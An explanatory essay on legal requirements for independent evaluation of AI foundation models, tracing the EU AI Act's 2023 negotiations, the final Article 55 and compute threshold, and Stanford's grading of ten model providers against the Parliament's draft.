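# Requiring independent evaluation of AI models: the rules, standards and measurement methods of 2023, and what followed

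## What a rule on independent AI evaluation has to settle

Independent evaluation of an AI model means that people outside the company that built it test what it can do and what harm it may cause. Some companies have invited outsiders to do this, but legal duties are newer. In June 2023, when few agreed methods for such tests existed, the European Parliament voted for a text that would have required developers of large AI models to involve independent experts in testing them. The EU has since written rules on appointing outside evaluators, and the US state of Illinois has passed a law requiring large AI developers to undergo an annual outside audit.

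### Models, tests and audits

The models at issue are foundation models, a term from the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of the report's examples is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 could do many tasks passably from a written request alone, including many that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. The corresponding term in the EU's AI Act, the law that came out of the 2023 negotiations, is "general-purpose AI model".

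The Stanford definition is hard for a regulator to apply to borderline cases. Weather data is clearly narrow and a chatbot's language model is clearly broad, but it is unclear how broad a model that only generates music is. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, says the wording may be too vague for a legal definition. It suggests that a regulator could instead list types of model design, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many topics, and count any model with those features as a foundation model.

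A model is also different from an AI system, which is the finished application built around a model, such as a program that uses a language model to rank job applicants. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and the company that develops either one and puts it on the market is its "provider".

Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how well it does it and what harm it may cause. A common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions and an answer key. Every model gets the same questions, so people can compare the scores. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers work without a fixed script and try to make the model fail or misbehave, for example by rewording a dangerous request until the model stops refusing it.

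An audit is a check by an outside body on whether an organisation does what a law, or its own policy, requires. The auditor may never examine the model itself. In a restaurant, a laboratory that cultures a sample of the soup for salmonella is evaluating the product, while an inspector who reads the fridge temperature log and asks whether the staff follow the hygiene plan is auditing the business. The soup can pass on the day of the sample even if the kitchen is badly run, and perfect records don't guarantee that the food is safe. So a law that requires an "independent audit" of an AI company may produce quite different information from one that requires "independent evaluation" of its model.

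### Five questions

Whatever the form of the check, a rule that makes it compulsory has to answer five questions:

1. Who evaluates?
2. With what access to the model and to the company?
3. What do they measure, and how?
4. What result is good enough?
5. What follows from a bad result?

Policymakers have proposed very different answers to the first question. In September 2026 Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, surveyed the field in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create a market of private verifiers who certify models against specific claims, a single testing organisation, or a government office that approves systems before release. Still others would place outside assessors inside the AI companies. Access varies as widely, from sending the model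 questions and reading the answers, as any customer can, to studying its parameters and code and the company's internal documents.

A poor answer to the third question can make a rule ineffective even when the evaluators are independent. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI-powered hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

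Regulators settled all five questions for car safety long ago. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in Europe, a national authority has to approve it, and one of the requirements is a frontal crash test under UN Regulation No. 94. A laboratory that the authority has designated, called a technical service, conducts or supervises the test. The manufacturer has to supply a complete car of that type. The car hits a deformable barrier at 56 kilometres an hour, with 40 per cent of its width overlapping the barrier and instrumented dummies in the front seats. The laboratory then calculates injury figures from the dummies' sensors. The head injury figure, which combines how hard and for how long the head decelerates, may not exceed 1,000. If the car fails, the authority does not approve that type for sale.

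The limit of 1,000 is meaningful only because the regulation also fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummy. Two independent, competent laboratories could disagree about the same car if each chose its own test speed. A rule for AI that requires an independent expert but does not specify the method has the same weakness, and adding a pass mark would not fix it.

There also have to be enough evaluators. EU rules on medical devices sort products into four classes by intended purpose and inherent risk, and for some classes the manufacturer must bring in an outside assessor before selling the device. When the EU tightened those rules, very few assessors had the necessary designation. The European Commission acknowledged in a later proposal to revise the rules that this shortage created bottlenecks.

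### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act takes its structure from the EU's law on ordinary products. Since 1985, EU legislators have followed a policy called the New Approach, under which they put only "essential requirements" into legislation and leave the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman about AI standards.

The process starts with a goal in the law. For example, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. (High-risk systems are those subject to stricter rules under the Act, such as those used in hiring, education and migration.) The Commission then asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, a technical document that turns the goal into something an engineer can carry out and check. If the Commission finds the standard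 satisfactory, it cites it in the Official Journal of the EU.

From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on AI standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since public authorities must disprove conformity. A standard on data quality therefore does not help a provider whose system fails on human oversight. *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the same presumption to general-purpose AI models, provided that a suitable standard exists and the Commission has cited it.

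Companies don't have to use a harmonised standard. According to the EU's guide for manufacturers, *Conformity assessment*, a company may rely on other standards or its own specifications, but must then explain in more detail how its product complies. A careful company can therefore do better than the standard, but most companies have a strong reason to follow it exactly, so the people who write it decide much of what the law means in practice.

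EU law offers two ways to check a product against the requirements. In the first, which the AI Act calls "internal control", the provider checks its own work. *Annex 6*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, sets out the steps: the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies its design and development process. The second way uses a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to assess certain products. Under *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system. Both routes begin with a company's processes and documents, so they are closer to inspecting how a product is made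 than to testing the product itself.

A designation covers only a particular field. A body that a country has notified for machinery should not certify protective equipment. The EU's guide warns manufacturers against "voluntary certificates" from bodies acting outside their competence, because these do not count as legal proof of compliance. Under this system, an evaluator needs both independence and recognised competence in the product it evaluates.

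Most high-risk AI systems never have to go to a notified body. *Article 43* of the Commission's edition sets out which ones do. For systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses other than biometrics, such as employment, education and access to essential services, the provider follows internal control without a notified body, whether or not a standard exists. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, the Commission's own substitute for them. If it has applied no standard, or only part of one, it must go to a notified body. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws.

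The Commission can later move the other listed uses to the notified-body route, but it must first consider how well self-checking has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change this basic split, but it added a role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, and that system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, with some exceptions. The Commission must have notified bodies do the work, and the provider pays them directly.

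The arrangement depends on standards arriving on time. If they do not, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have declined the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or deals insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same point.

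A recital of the 2024 Act describes common specifications as "an exceptional fall back solution", and the Commission has been reluctant to use them. The news service MLex reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that the Commission had no current plans for any under the AI Act, although the standards for high-risk systems were late. Legislators gave providers more time instead. The 2026 amendments, described in the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

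### One purpose or many

This system works best when everyone knows what a product is for. A toaster's likely dangers, for example, are burns, shocks and fire, and a committee can write a test for each. A manufacturer or a notified body can then run the tests and be reasonably sure it has covered the ordinary ways a toaster could hurt someone.

A foundation model has no such list. *A law for foundation models*, an analysis published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2023, argued that the product-safety approach could not be applied to foundation models at all, because developers cannot foresee many of the ways others will use them. The AI Act's original design added to the problem by sorting AI into risk classes according to use. A company that turned a model into a hiring tool, rather than the model's developer, would have been responsible for the whole product, including faults from the model's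 training. Yet the company could not have inspected the training data or found out what the developer had left untested.

Throughout 2023, there was disagreement about how much of this burden belongs to the developer. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of recommendations to the negotiators, asked them to balance rules on the models, or on their application, against placing responsibility "at the right level within the technology stack", meaning with the right company in the chain from model to finished product. The OECD-hosted analysis tended to place more responsibility on the developer. It used the example of language bias. Over 60 per cent of websites are in English, so OpenAI could know that the training data for its model GPT-4 was skewed before anyone had chosen a use for the model. That seems right for risks that are present in every application of the model,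 and an evaluator can look for those in the model itself. But whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly also depends on what the tool's maker does with the model.

In early 2023 EU lawmakers had hardly begun to work this out. The Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU's member governments had agreed their position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 2023), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal did not explicitly cover foundation models, which were still a niche when officials prepared it in 2019 and 2020. By April 2023 the Parliament's negotiators were circulating a draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), that called these models "a recent development" and asked for independent experts to take part in evaluating them. It also said that "coordination on benchmarking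 is needed" to establish how to measure AI systems against the standards.

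## The European Parliament's 2023 clause and the final AI Act

On 14 June 2023, the Parliament adopted as its official position an amended version of the draft its negotiators had been circulating in April. The vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary. Before the Act could become law, the Parliament had to agree a text with the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, in talks known as trilogues because the Commission also takes part. By the time those talks ended in December 2023, the provider's duties no longer mentioned independent experts.

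### A duty or an example?

Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament adopted sets out rules that a provider must meet before it puts a foundation model on the market. The article mentions independent experts twice. Under point (a) of the second paragraph, a provider must show that it has identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts". Under point (c), it must build the model to reach appropriate levels of six qualities. It must assess them by suitable methods, "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts", extensive testing and documented analysis.

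Point (c) requires the use of appropriate methods and mentions independent experts only after the words "such as", so it is weaker than the requirement to bring in independent experts that people often describe. The drafting is loose, and a lawyer could argue about how far "such as" reaches. It may introduce all three methods as examples, or only the first, in which case documented analysis and extensive testing would be compulsory. On either reading, the independent experts are part of an example.

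An example in a law still has some influence. A regulator could have asked a provider that relied on its own staff to show that its method was as good as the one the legislators had named, and a cautious company would probably have hired an outside evaluator to avoid having to do so.

However, Recital 60h suggests the opposite. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create duties.) The reason it gives for the soft wording is that too few people know how to check whether a foundation model meets legal requirements, and that methods for outside audits are not yet mature. It describes the industry's own methods, such as red-teaming, as "internal assessments" that could include independent evaluators, among other measures.

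Where the Parliament wanted compulsory outside assessment, it wrote far more detailed rules. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the same text provides for assessment by a notified body, which must be independent, competent and free from conflicts of interest, and must meet minimum cybersecurity requirements. After exhausting all other reasonable ways to check a system, the body could make a reasoned request to examine the trained model and its parameters. By contrast, Article 28b doesn't define independence for its experts, specify who pays them, or give them any right of access. A company could have paid a sympathetic expert to briefly test the public version of its chatbot and claimed to have followed the example in the law.

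### Six qualities and how to measure them

Point (c) requires appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity. In 2023 the means of measuring them were very uneven.

| Quality | What it means for a model | Measures available in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well it does the tasks people give it | Many public benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, but no agreed set |
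| Predictability | Whether people can foresee what it will do | Partial: OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, but developers could not forecast every ability |
| Interpretability | Whether people can work out why it gave a particular answer | No accepted measure; researchers could explain small parts of some models |
| Corrigibility | Whether people can correct it or switch it off without resistance | No accepted measure; mainly a topic in AI safety theory |
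| Safety | Whether it avoids causing harm | Tests for particular harms, such as abusive language, but no overall measure |
| Cybersecurity | Whether attackers can steal it, tamper with it or trick it | Established methods for servers and networks, but not for attacks on the model itself, such as planting false training data |

Performance and ordinary computer security had widely used methods, predictability and safety had only partial ones, and the other two had none that a regulator could have relied on. None of the six had an agreed pass mark. Recital 60g excludes simpler, narrower models from the definition of foundation models because of their "greater interpretability", which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The Parliament therefore assumed that foundation models were hard to interpret, yet required an appropriate level of interpretability from them. A provider trying to comply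 would have had to decide what level was appropriate and defend its choice to a regulator.

In the paragraph's closing sentence, the legislators tried to fill the gap. Providers would have had to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including where harmonised standards or common specifications reflect it, and "the latest assessment and measurement methods", in particular those in official guidance on benchmarking. Taking a method into account doesn't require complying with it, so a provider with good reasons could have departed from a benchmark. But it couldn't have ignored a useful new test merely because no standards committee had adopted it yet.

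The duty in point (c) would also have applied before the missing standards were published. Point (d) of the same paragraph, which requires providers to use standards to reduce energy consumption, expressly does not apply until those standards are out, but point (c) has no such exception. The Parliament was willing to wait for a standard on electricity use, which is fairly easy to measure, but not for one on corrigibility. Standards would not have arrived quickly, since under a recital the Commission had until two months after the Act's entry into force just to request the first of them.

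Two further articles say who would write the benchmarking guidance. Article 15(1a) concerns the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. It tells the AI Office, in this text a separate EU body, to bring together "national and international metrology and benchmarking authorities" and to issue non-binding guidance on how to measure those qualities. Metrology is the science of measurement, and national metrology institutes are the bodies that make sure a kilogram in one laboratory is a kilogram in another. Article 58a gives the AI Office and the European benchmarking authorities a wider task. They have to develop "cost-effective guidance and capabilities" for measuring AI systems and their components, and foundation models in particular. ("Capabilities" here means the ability to run tests, not the abilities of a model.)

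The intended division of labour was sensible. A standards committee might write that a model must resist attempts to extract personal data, and measurement experts would then work out how many attempts a tester should make, of what kind, and how to count a success. But Article 58a requires the experts to work from the state of the art as reflected in harmonised standards, among other things, and there were no harmonised standards for AI. It also sets no deadline and doesn't require pass marks.

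### Putting test results in public

The Parliament also wanted the public to see test results. Each foundation model would have needed an entry in an EU database. Under Section C of Annex VIII, the entry would have covered the model's abilities and limits, the risks its provider had not reduced and why, and the computing power used in training. It would also have described the model's performance, "including on public benchmarks or state of the art industry benchmarks", and the results of "relevant internal and external testing". The database was to be free, public and machine-readable, so a researcher could have compared models without asking permission.

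This might have done more for outside testing than Article 28b itself. A provider that had never let an outsider test its model would have had little to write under external testing, and customers and journalists would have noticed. But the word "or" in the list would have let a provider choose the benchmarks on which its model did best. The list also seems to have been drafted hastily. The item on benchmarks sits by mistake inside the item on computing power, so there are two items numbered 8, and the list's heading cites the wrong point of Article 28b.

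All of these duties applied to every provider of a foundation model, including those that gave their models away under an open-source licence. A university group would have needed a quality management system, extensive documentation kept for ten years, and a database entry, just as OpenAI would. These are substantial costs for a small developer, and the negotiators soon began looking for ways to limit the heavier duties to fewer companies.

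### Spain's plan for vetted testers

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a compromise between the Parliament and the governments. The Parliament wanted rules for AI models, while the governments' 2022 position covered only general-purpose AI systems, the products built on such models. On 17 October Spain sent the other governments a plan that covered both models and systems, in a note on the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

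Under this plan every provider of a foundation model would document the model, including its own red-teaming. It would also evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools (i.e. benchmarks)". Providers of "very capable" models would have further duties:

- before release, regular red-teaming by outside testers whom the AI Office had vetted, with the results going to the Office;
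- a system for assessing and reducing risks;
- after release, regular compliance checks, organised by the Office and carried out by independent auditors or researchers.

The duty to use vetted testers would also cover widely used general-purpose systems. Spain put the provisional threshold at 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

This plan would require providers to use outsiders, with no "such as" to make them optional. The AI Office would keep a register of approved testers, based on the "trusted flaggers" in the EU's Digital Services Act, whose reports of illegal content must be given priority by online platforms. Testers would try to break the model, while separate auditors would check whether the provider had met its transparency duties. The Office could suspend a model as a last resort if something went badly wrong.

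Spain's plan therefore addressed two questions that Article 28b had left open: who evaluates a model and what can follow from an evaluation. It did not specify how much access the testers would get or what counts as a good enough result. The note explained that "there are not yet tools and methodologies to predict and measure" what the most capable models can do. The plan used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in until the Commission could specify a better measure.

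Two groups of companies objected, on different grounds. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, complained of higher operating costs and slower market entry, and called the vetting scheme "not sufficiently clear". The companies accepted outside testing but proposed to exempt any provider that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use, subject to protection for trade secrets. Providers of closed models would have to use vetted testers before release and undergo independent audits afterwards.

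Exempting open models makes some sense, because outsiders can study them without asking the developer. But the scheme would not have required anyone to do so, and a model that anyone can test may still not have been tested by someone competent. Open release also adds a risk, because users with a copy of a model may be able to remove its safety filters. An exemption based on size or resources seems a better way to reduce the burden on small developers than one based on openness.

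Google's objection was more directly about testing. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a paper from October 2023, Google called it disproportionate to require red-teaming by outsiders for all models. It argued that the industry had no settled standards for how much access testers should have, which weaknesses they should look for, or how they should report their findings. It also warned that there might be too few qualified people, and that one tester could learn the secrets of several competing companies. Google suggested requiring providers to disclose their red-teaming methods and procedures, but not the results, which could help attackers.

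Much of this was accurate in 2023. The worry about qualified people was particularly fair, because a register of vetted testers is useful only if it has enough people on it. The confidentiality problem looks more manageable, since accountants and product laboratories already work for competing clients under confidentiality rules. A lack of standards is a reason to phase in a requirement for outside testing, or to build the standards first, but not to reject the requirement permanently.

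Google thought performance benchmarks were the best way to decide which models needed closer scrutiny, and compared them to crash tests for cars. Its other proposals don't fit that comparison. Crash tests have a fixed method and a legal limit, but Google wanted voluntary codes to set the evaluations and thresholds. It also suggested that developers disclose how they test their models but not the results, which would be like carmakers describing their crash tests without publishing the outcomes.

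Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the civil-society groups that firmly argued for requirements on foundation models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting these models would go against the spirit of the Act.

### How the duty shrank in November

By early November the Parliament had dropped its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports. Spain turned its own plan into a draft text on 5 November, and two days later it proposed how the EU would supervise the rules. Only the Commission would investigate providers, and it could demand access to a model to do so. It could carry out audits itself or delegate them to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council’s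 Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*.

The access power was a clear improvement on October, but the testing rule had become weaker. In October, the testers had to be outsiders. The most capable models would still undergo red-teaming, but Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the new rule as allowing "internal or qualified external red teams", so a provider could use its own employees.

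Later that month, the governments of Italy, France and Germany opposed binding rules on models altogether. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), their non-paper (an informal document for discussion), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory element would be a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. It might report bias studies and red-teaming results. An official body could check that developers applied the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the codes over an observation period and did not correct the problem.

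The three governments argued that the AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than the technology as such, and that the risks lie in the uses. They also opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, an objection close to Google's point about missing standards. The first argument doesn't fit risks that all uses of a model share, such as the risk that it will explain how to make a weapon. The second is stronger, but a model card contains only what the developer chose to test and report, and the proposal provided for no outside tester to check the figures.

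France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, and with any one other member state they could have blocked the law in the Council. The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It used the term "general-purpose AI models", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023), and the final Act uses the same term.

Supporters of outside testing had lost much ground by Spain's next draft, dated 28 November, which removed the vetted testers from the list of duties. This version of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out "only very limited obligations". Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable or most widely used ones, the provider would also have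 to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack and help the Commission draw up codes of practice. Outside testing appeared only in an annex on documentation, which required providers to describe any "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing" where applicable.

The member states' ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* (2023) reports. On the same day, Stanford CRFM published a compromise proposal that would have restored a role for outside evaluators. Under it, all providers would publish basic information, including results on both public and industry benchmarks (the Parliament's text had "or"). Providers of "high-impact" models would also red-team their own models, report the results to the AI Office, and give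 independent auditors enough access to do their work. The Office would certify the auditors and decide their level of access case by case, after hearing both the provider and the auditor.

Stanford CRFM's plan was the most complete answer in the negotiation to the question of evaluators' access to models. Its certification step also addressed the risk that a developer would choose a friendly professor as its evaluator. Stanford CRFM presented the plan as common ground between the negotiators rather than as ideal regulation, and took the idea of outside audits from Spain's earlier position.

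It argued that most of the basic disclosures would be cheap because developers already run evaluations for their own business decisions. It acknowledged leaving out the cost of legal staff, and suggested exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. It had no firm figures for the stricter tier, but reasonably argued that companies able to pay for a high-impact model could probably pay for an audit too, which leaves open whether there were enough auditors.

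### What the final Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models have two tiers. All providers have some duties, mostly to document the model and pass on information. The duty to evaluate a model under standardised protocols, which Spain's November draft would have applied to all providers, applies only to models with systemic risk.

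The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers do with decimal numbers. There is a common rule of thumb for estimating this figure. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

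OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Spain's November draft had set the threshold at 10^26. Llama would have fallen below that, but the draft could still have covered it under an alternative test of 10,000 business users.

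*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, cites estimates by the research group Epoch that eight models from seven developers were above the threshold when the Act entered into force. Besides Llama, they included GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

Google had argued against any such threshold in its October paper. It said that two models can use the same amount of computation while only one of them has had careful data checks and safety testing, and that better training methods can produce a capable model with less computation. Both points are correct, but the threshold is used to decide which models must be examined, and it can do that without measuring how dangerous they are. It is practical for this purpose because a developer can calculate the figure before release, when the number of users is still unknown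 and the benchmarks may be in dispute. A provider can also challenge the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, such as evaluation results or the number of users.

Article 55(1)(a) replaced the Parliament's clause for models in the upper tier. It requires providers to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", wording taken almost unchanged from the Spanish drafts. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

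Article 55 is stricter than the 2023 text in some respects. It requires model evaluation, which the Parliament had offered only as an example of an appropriate method, and it also requires adversarial testing. Providers must evaluate their models in accordance with standardised methods, whereas the Parliament wanted them to take the latest measurement methods into account. This is a demanding requirement because the field has few agreed protocols, and European standards bodies had not produced one for general-purpose models when the Act was adopted. But Article 55 omits the list of six qualities, so providers do not have to show an appropriate level of corrigibility or interpretability, and the evaluation focuses on systemic risk instead.

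Article 55 does not mention independent experts. They appear in recital 114, under which providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A provider can satisfy that wording with its own staff alone if internal testing is appropriate, and a recital cannot impose a duty in any case. The Act as adopted therefore did not make outside testing compulsory. The Parliament's text had not done so either, so the change on this point is smaller than it first seems. Spain's October plan, which lasted about three weeks, was the only proposal by a party to the talks that clearly required outside testing.

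The final Act also dropped public access to the results. Providers must record their evaluations in the technical documentation, and those in the upper tier must describe any internal or external adversarial testing. Providers give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but there is no public database entry with benchmark scores.

Bommasani and colleagues at the Stanford center classified every duty in the Act that concerns general-purpose models. They found 25, most of which require a provider to give information to governments or to companies that build on the model. The only thing a provider must disclose to the public is a summary of the training data. Most duties to take some action apply to providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers of other models have only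 one such duty, which concerns copyright.

The same analysis compares the Act with the Parliament's text and with Stanford's December proposal. The maximum fine rose from 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 10 million euros in the Parliament's version to 3 per cent or 15 million euros. The Act adopts the two-tier structure that Stanford and Spain had both proposed, but its default test is computation rather than Stanford's preferred measure, a model's demonstrated impact on the market. It omits Stanford's proposed access for independent auditors and its proposed channel for users and other outsiders to report harm.

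The final Act kept little of Parliament's proposal for benchmarking authorities. Article 58a of Parliament's text would have required named authorities to develop both guidance and the means to test foundation models. Article 15 of the final Act only has the Commission "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks for high-risk systems, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes.

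Two other parts of the Act can still lead to evaluation by outsiders. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and such a code can be more specific than Article 55 about who should test a model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

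## Stanford's June 2023 test of ten model providers

On 15 June 2023, a day after the Parliament adopted its text, four researchers at Stanford CRFM published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They graded ten providers, each on its flagship model, and concluded that the providers largely did not comply.

### How the researchers scored

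The team found 22 requirements for providers of foundation models in the Parliament's text, most of them in Article 28b and in the annex on the public database. It kept the 12 that it could judge from public information: three on training data, two on computing power and energy, four on the model itself and three on deployment. The text includes no method for grading any of these, so the team wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each one, which made the highest possible total 48.

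The two lead authors first scored every provider separately, which gave 120 grades each. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the matches two people would get by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two graders' kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If both had used the five grades equally often, they would have matched by chance a fifth of the time, and 0.74 would mean that they matched on about 95 of the 120 grades. All four authors then settled the final grades in a panel discussion. A kappa this high suggests that members of the team could apply the scales consistently, but it is not evidence that a regulator or a court would have read the law in the same way.

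BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, had the highest total, 36. GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, came second with 29, according to The Decoder. Tech Brew (2023) gives 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) lists the lowest totals, 7 for Anthropic and 5 for Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, later joined the objection to Spain's plan for vetted testers.

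Open and closed developers lost points in different categories. EleutherAI earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing power, but only 10 of the other 28. Google earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment and 16 of the other 36. This makes sense because a group that gives its model away usually also explains how it built the model, but can't monitor how people use their copies. A company that sells access can monitor use, but may see its training data as a trade secret or a legal risk.

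### Could a provider have complied?

Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was already feasible. Their main evidence was a combined score for OpenAI and Hugging Face/BigScience. They took the higher of the two providers' grades on each requirement, for a total of 42 out of 48, or almost 90 per cent.

The figure shows that most of the individual disclosures were possible, since at least one of the two had already made them, but not that one organisation could make them all. BLOOM's developers could be open about their data partly because they weren't protecting a commercial product. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that it was withholding details of the model's size, hardware and training data because of competition and safety. The Stanford researchers replied that the obstacle was incentives, and that if regulation or an industry standard made every provider disclose, none would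 be at a disadvantage. They thought many providers could score in the high 30s or 40s by making plausible changes. Their argument about incentives is persuasive for disclosures such as energy use, but less so for copyright, where full disclosure might have given a plaintiff the evidence for a lawsuit.

Even the combined score fell six points short. At least one of those points was lost because none of the ten providers explained why a model's remaining risks could not be reduced.

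### The grades for evaluation and testing

Two of the 12 requirements cover the same subject as Article 28b's clause on independent experts. *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, which the team published with the study, explains how a provider could earn points.

| Requirement | Points available |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1 for measuring accuracy on several benchmarks; 1 for unintentional harms, such as bias; 1 for intentional harms, such as malicious use; 1 for other factors, such as robustness |
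| Testing | Up to 2 for disclosing significant internal tests and their results; 1 for evaluation by outsiders who had access to the model; 1 for red-teaming by outsiders |

A provider could therefore get half marks for testing without involving any outsider. The study's example of outside evaluation is HELM, a set of benchmarks run by the same Stanford centre, so a company could gain a point by letting the researchers' colleagues test its model. Results don't affect the score on either scale, so a model that did badly on a bias test would earn the same point as one that did well.

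Many providers still did poorly, generally scoring 0 or 1 out of 4 in four areas: evaluation and testing, copyright, energy and risk reduction.

### The requirement left out

The requirement that mentions independent experts for model evaluation was not among the 12. The researchers called it "appropriate levels", after the duty to reach appropriate levels of the six qualities. They excluded it and four others (registration, compliance before release, quality management and safeguards against illegal content) as too ill-defined to assess until the Act was in place. They dropped the remaining five as trivial (such as giving the provider's name), premature, or covered by another requirement.

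Article 28b also mentions independent experts in its duty to identify and reduce risks. The team graded that duty by giving points for listing risks, listing countermeasures, showing how well those worked and justifying any remaining risk, but gave none for involving an expert. So neither of the article's references to independent experts affected the scores directly, and the only credit for outside testing came from the two points in the testing scale.

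It was reasonable to leave out "appropriate levels". Corrigibility had no accepted measure or pass mark, so nobody could have worked out from public documents whether GPT-4 was corrigible enough. But the omission means that a provider with a perfect 48 could still have broken the law, and BLOOM's 36 points are 75 per cent of the marks on the 12 requirements that were easiest to check. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scores "underestimate the difficulty of compliance with all 22 requirements". However, they claim in the introduction, without this warning, that compliance was feasible.

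### Missing standards and missing auditors

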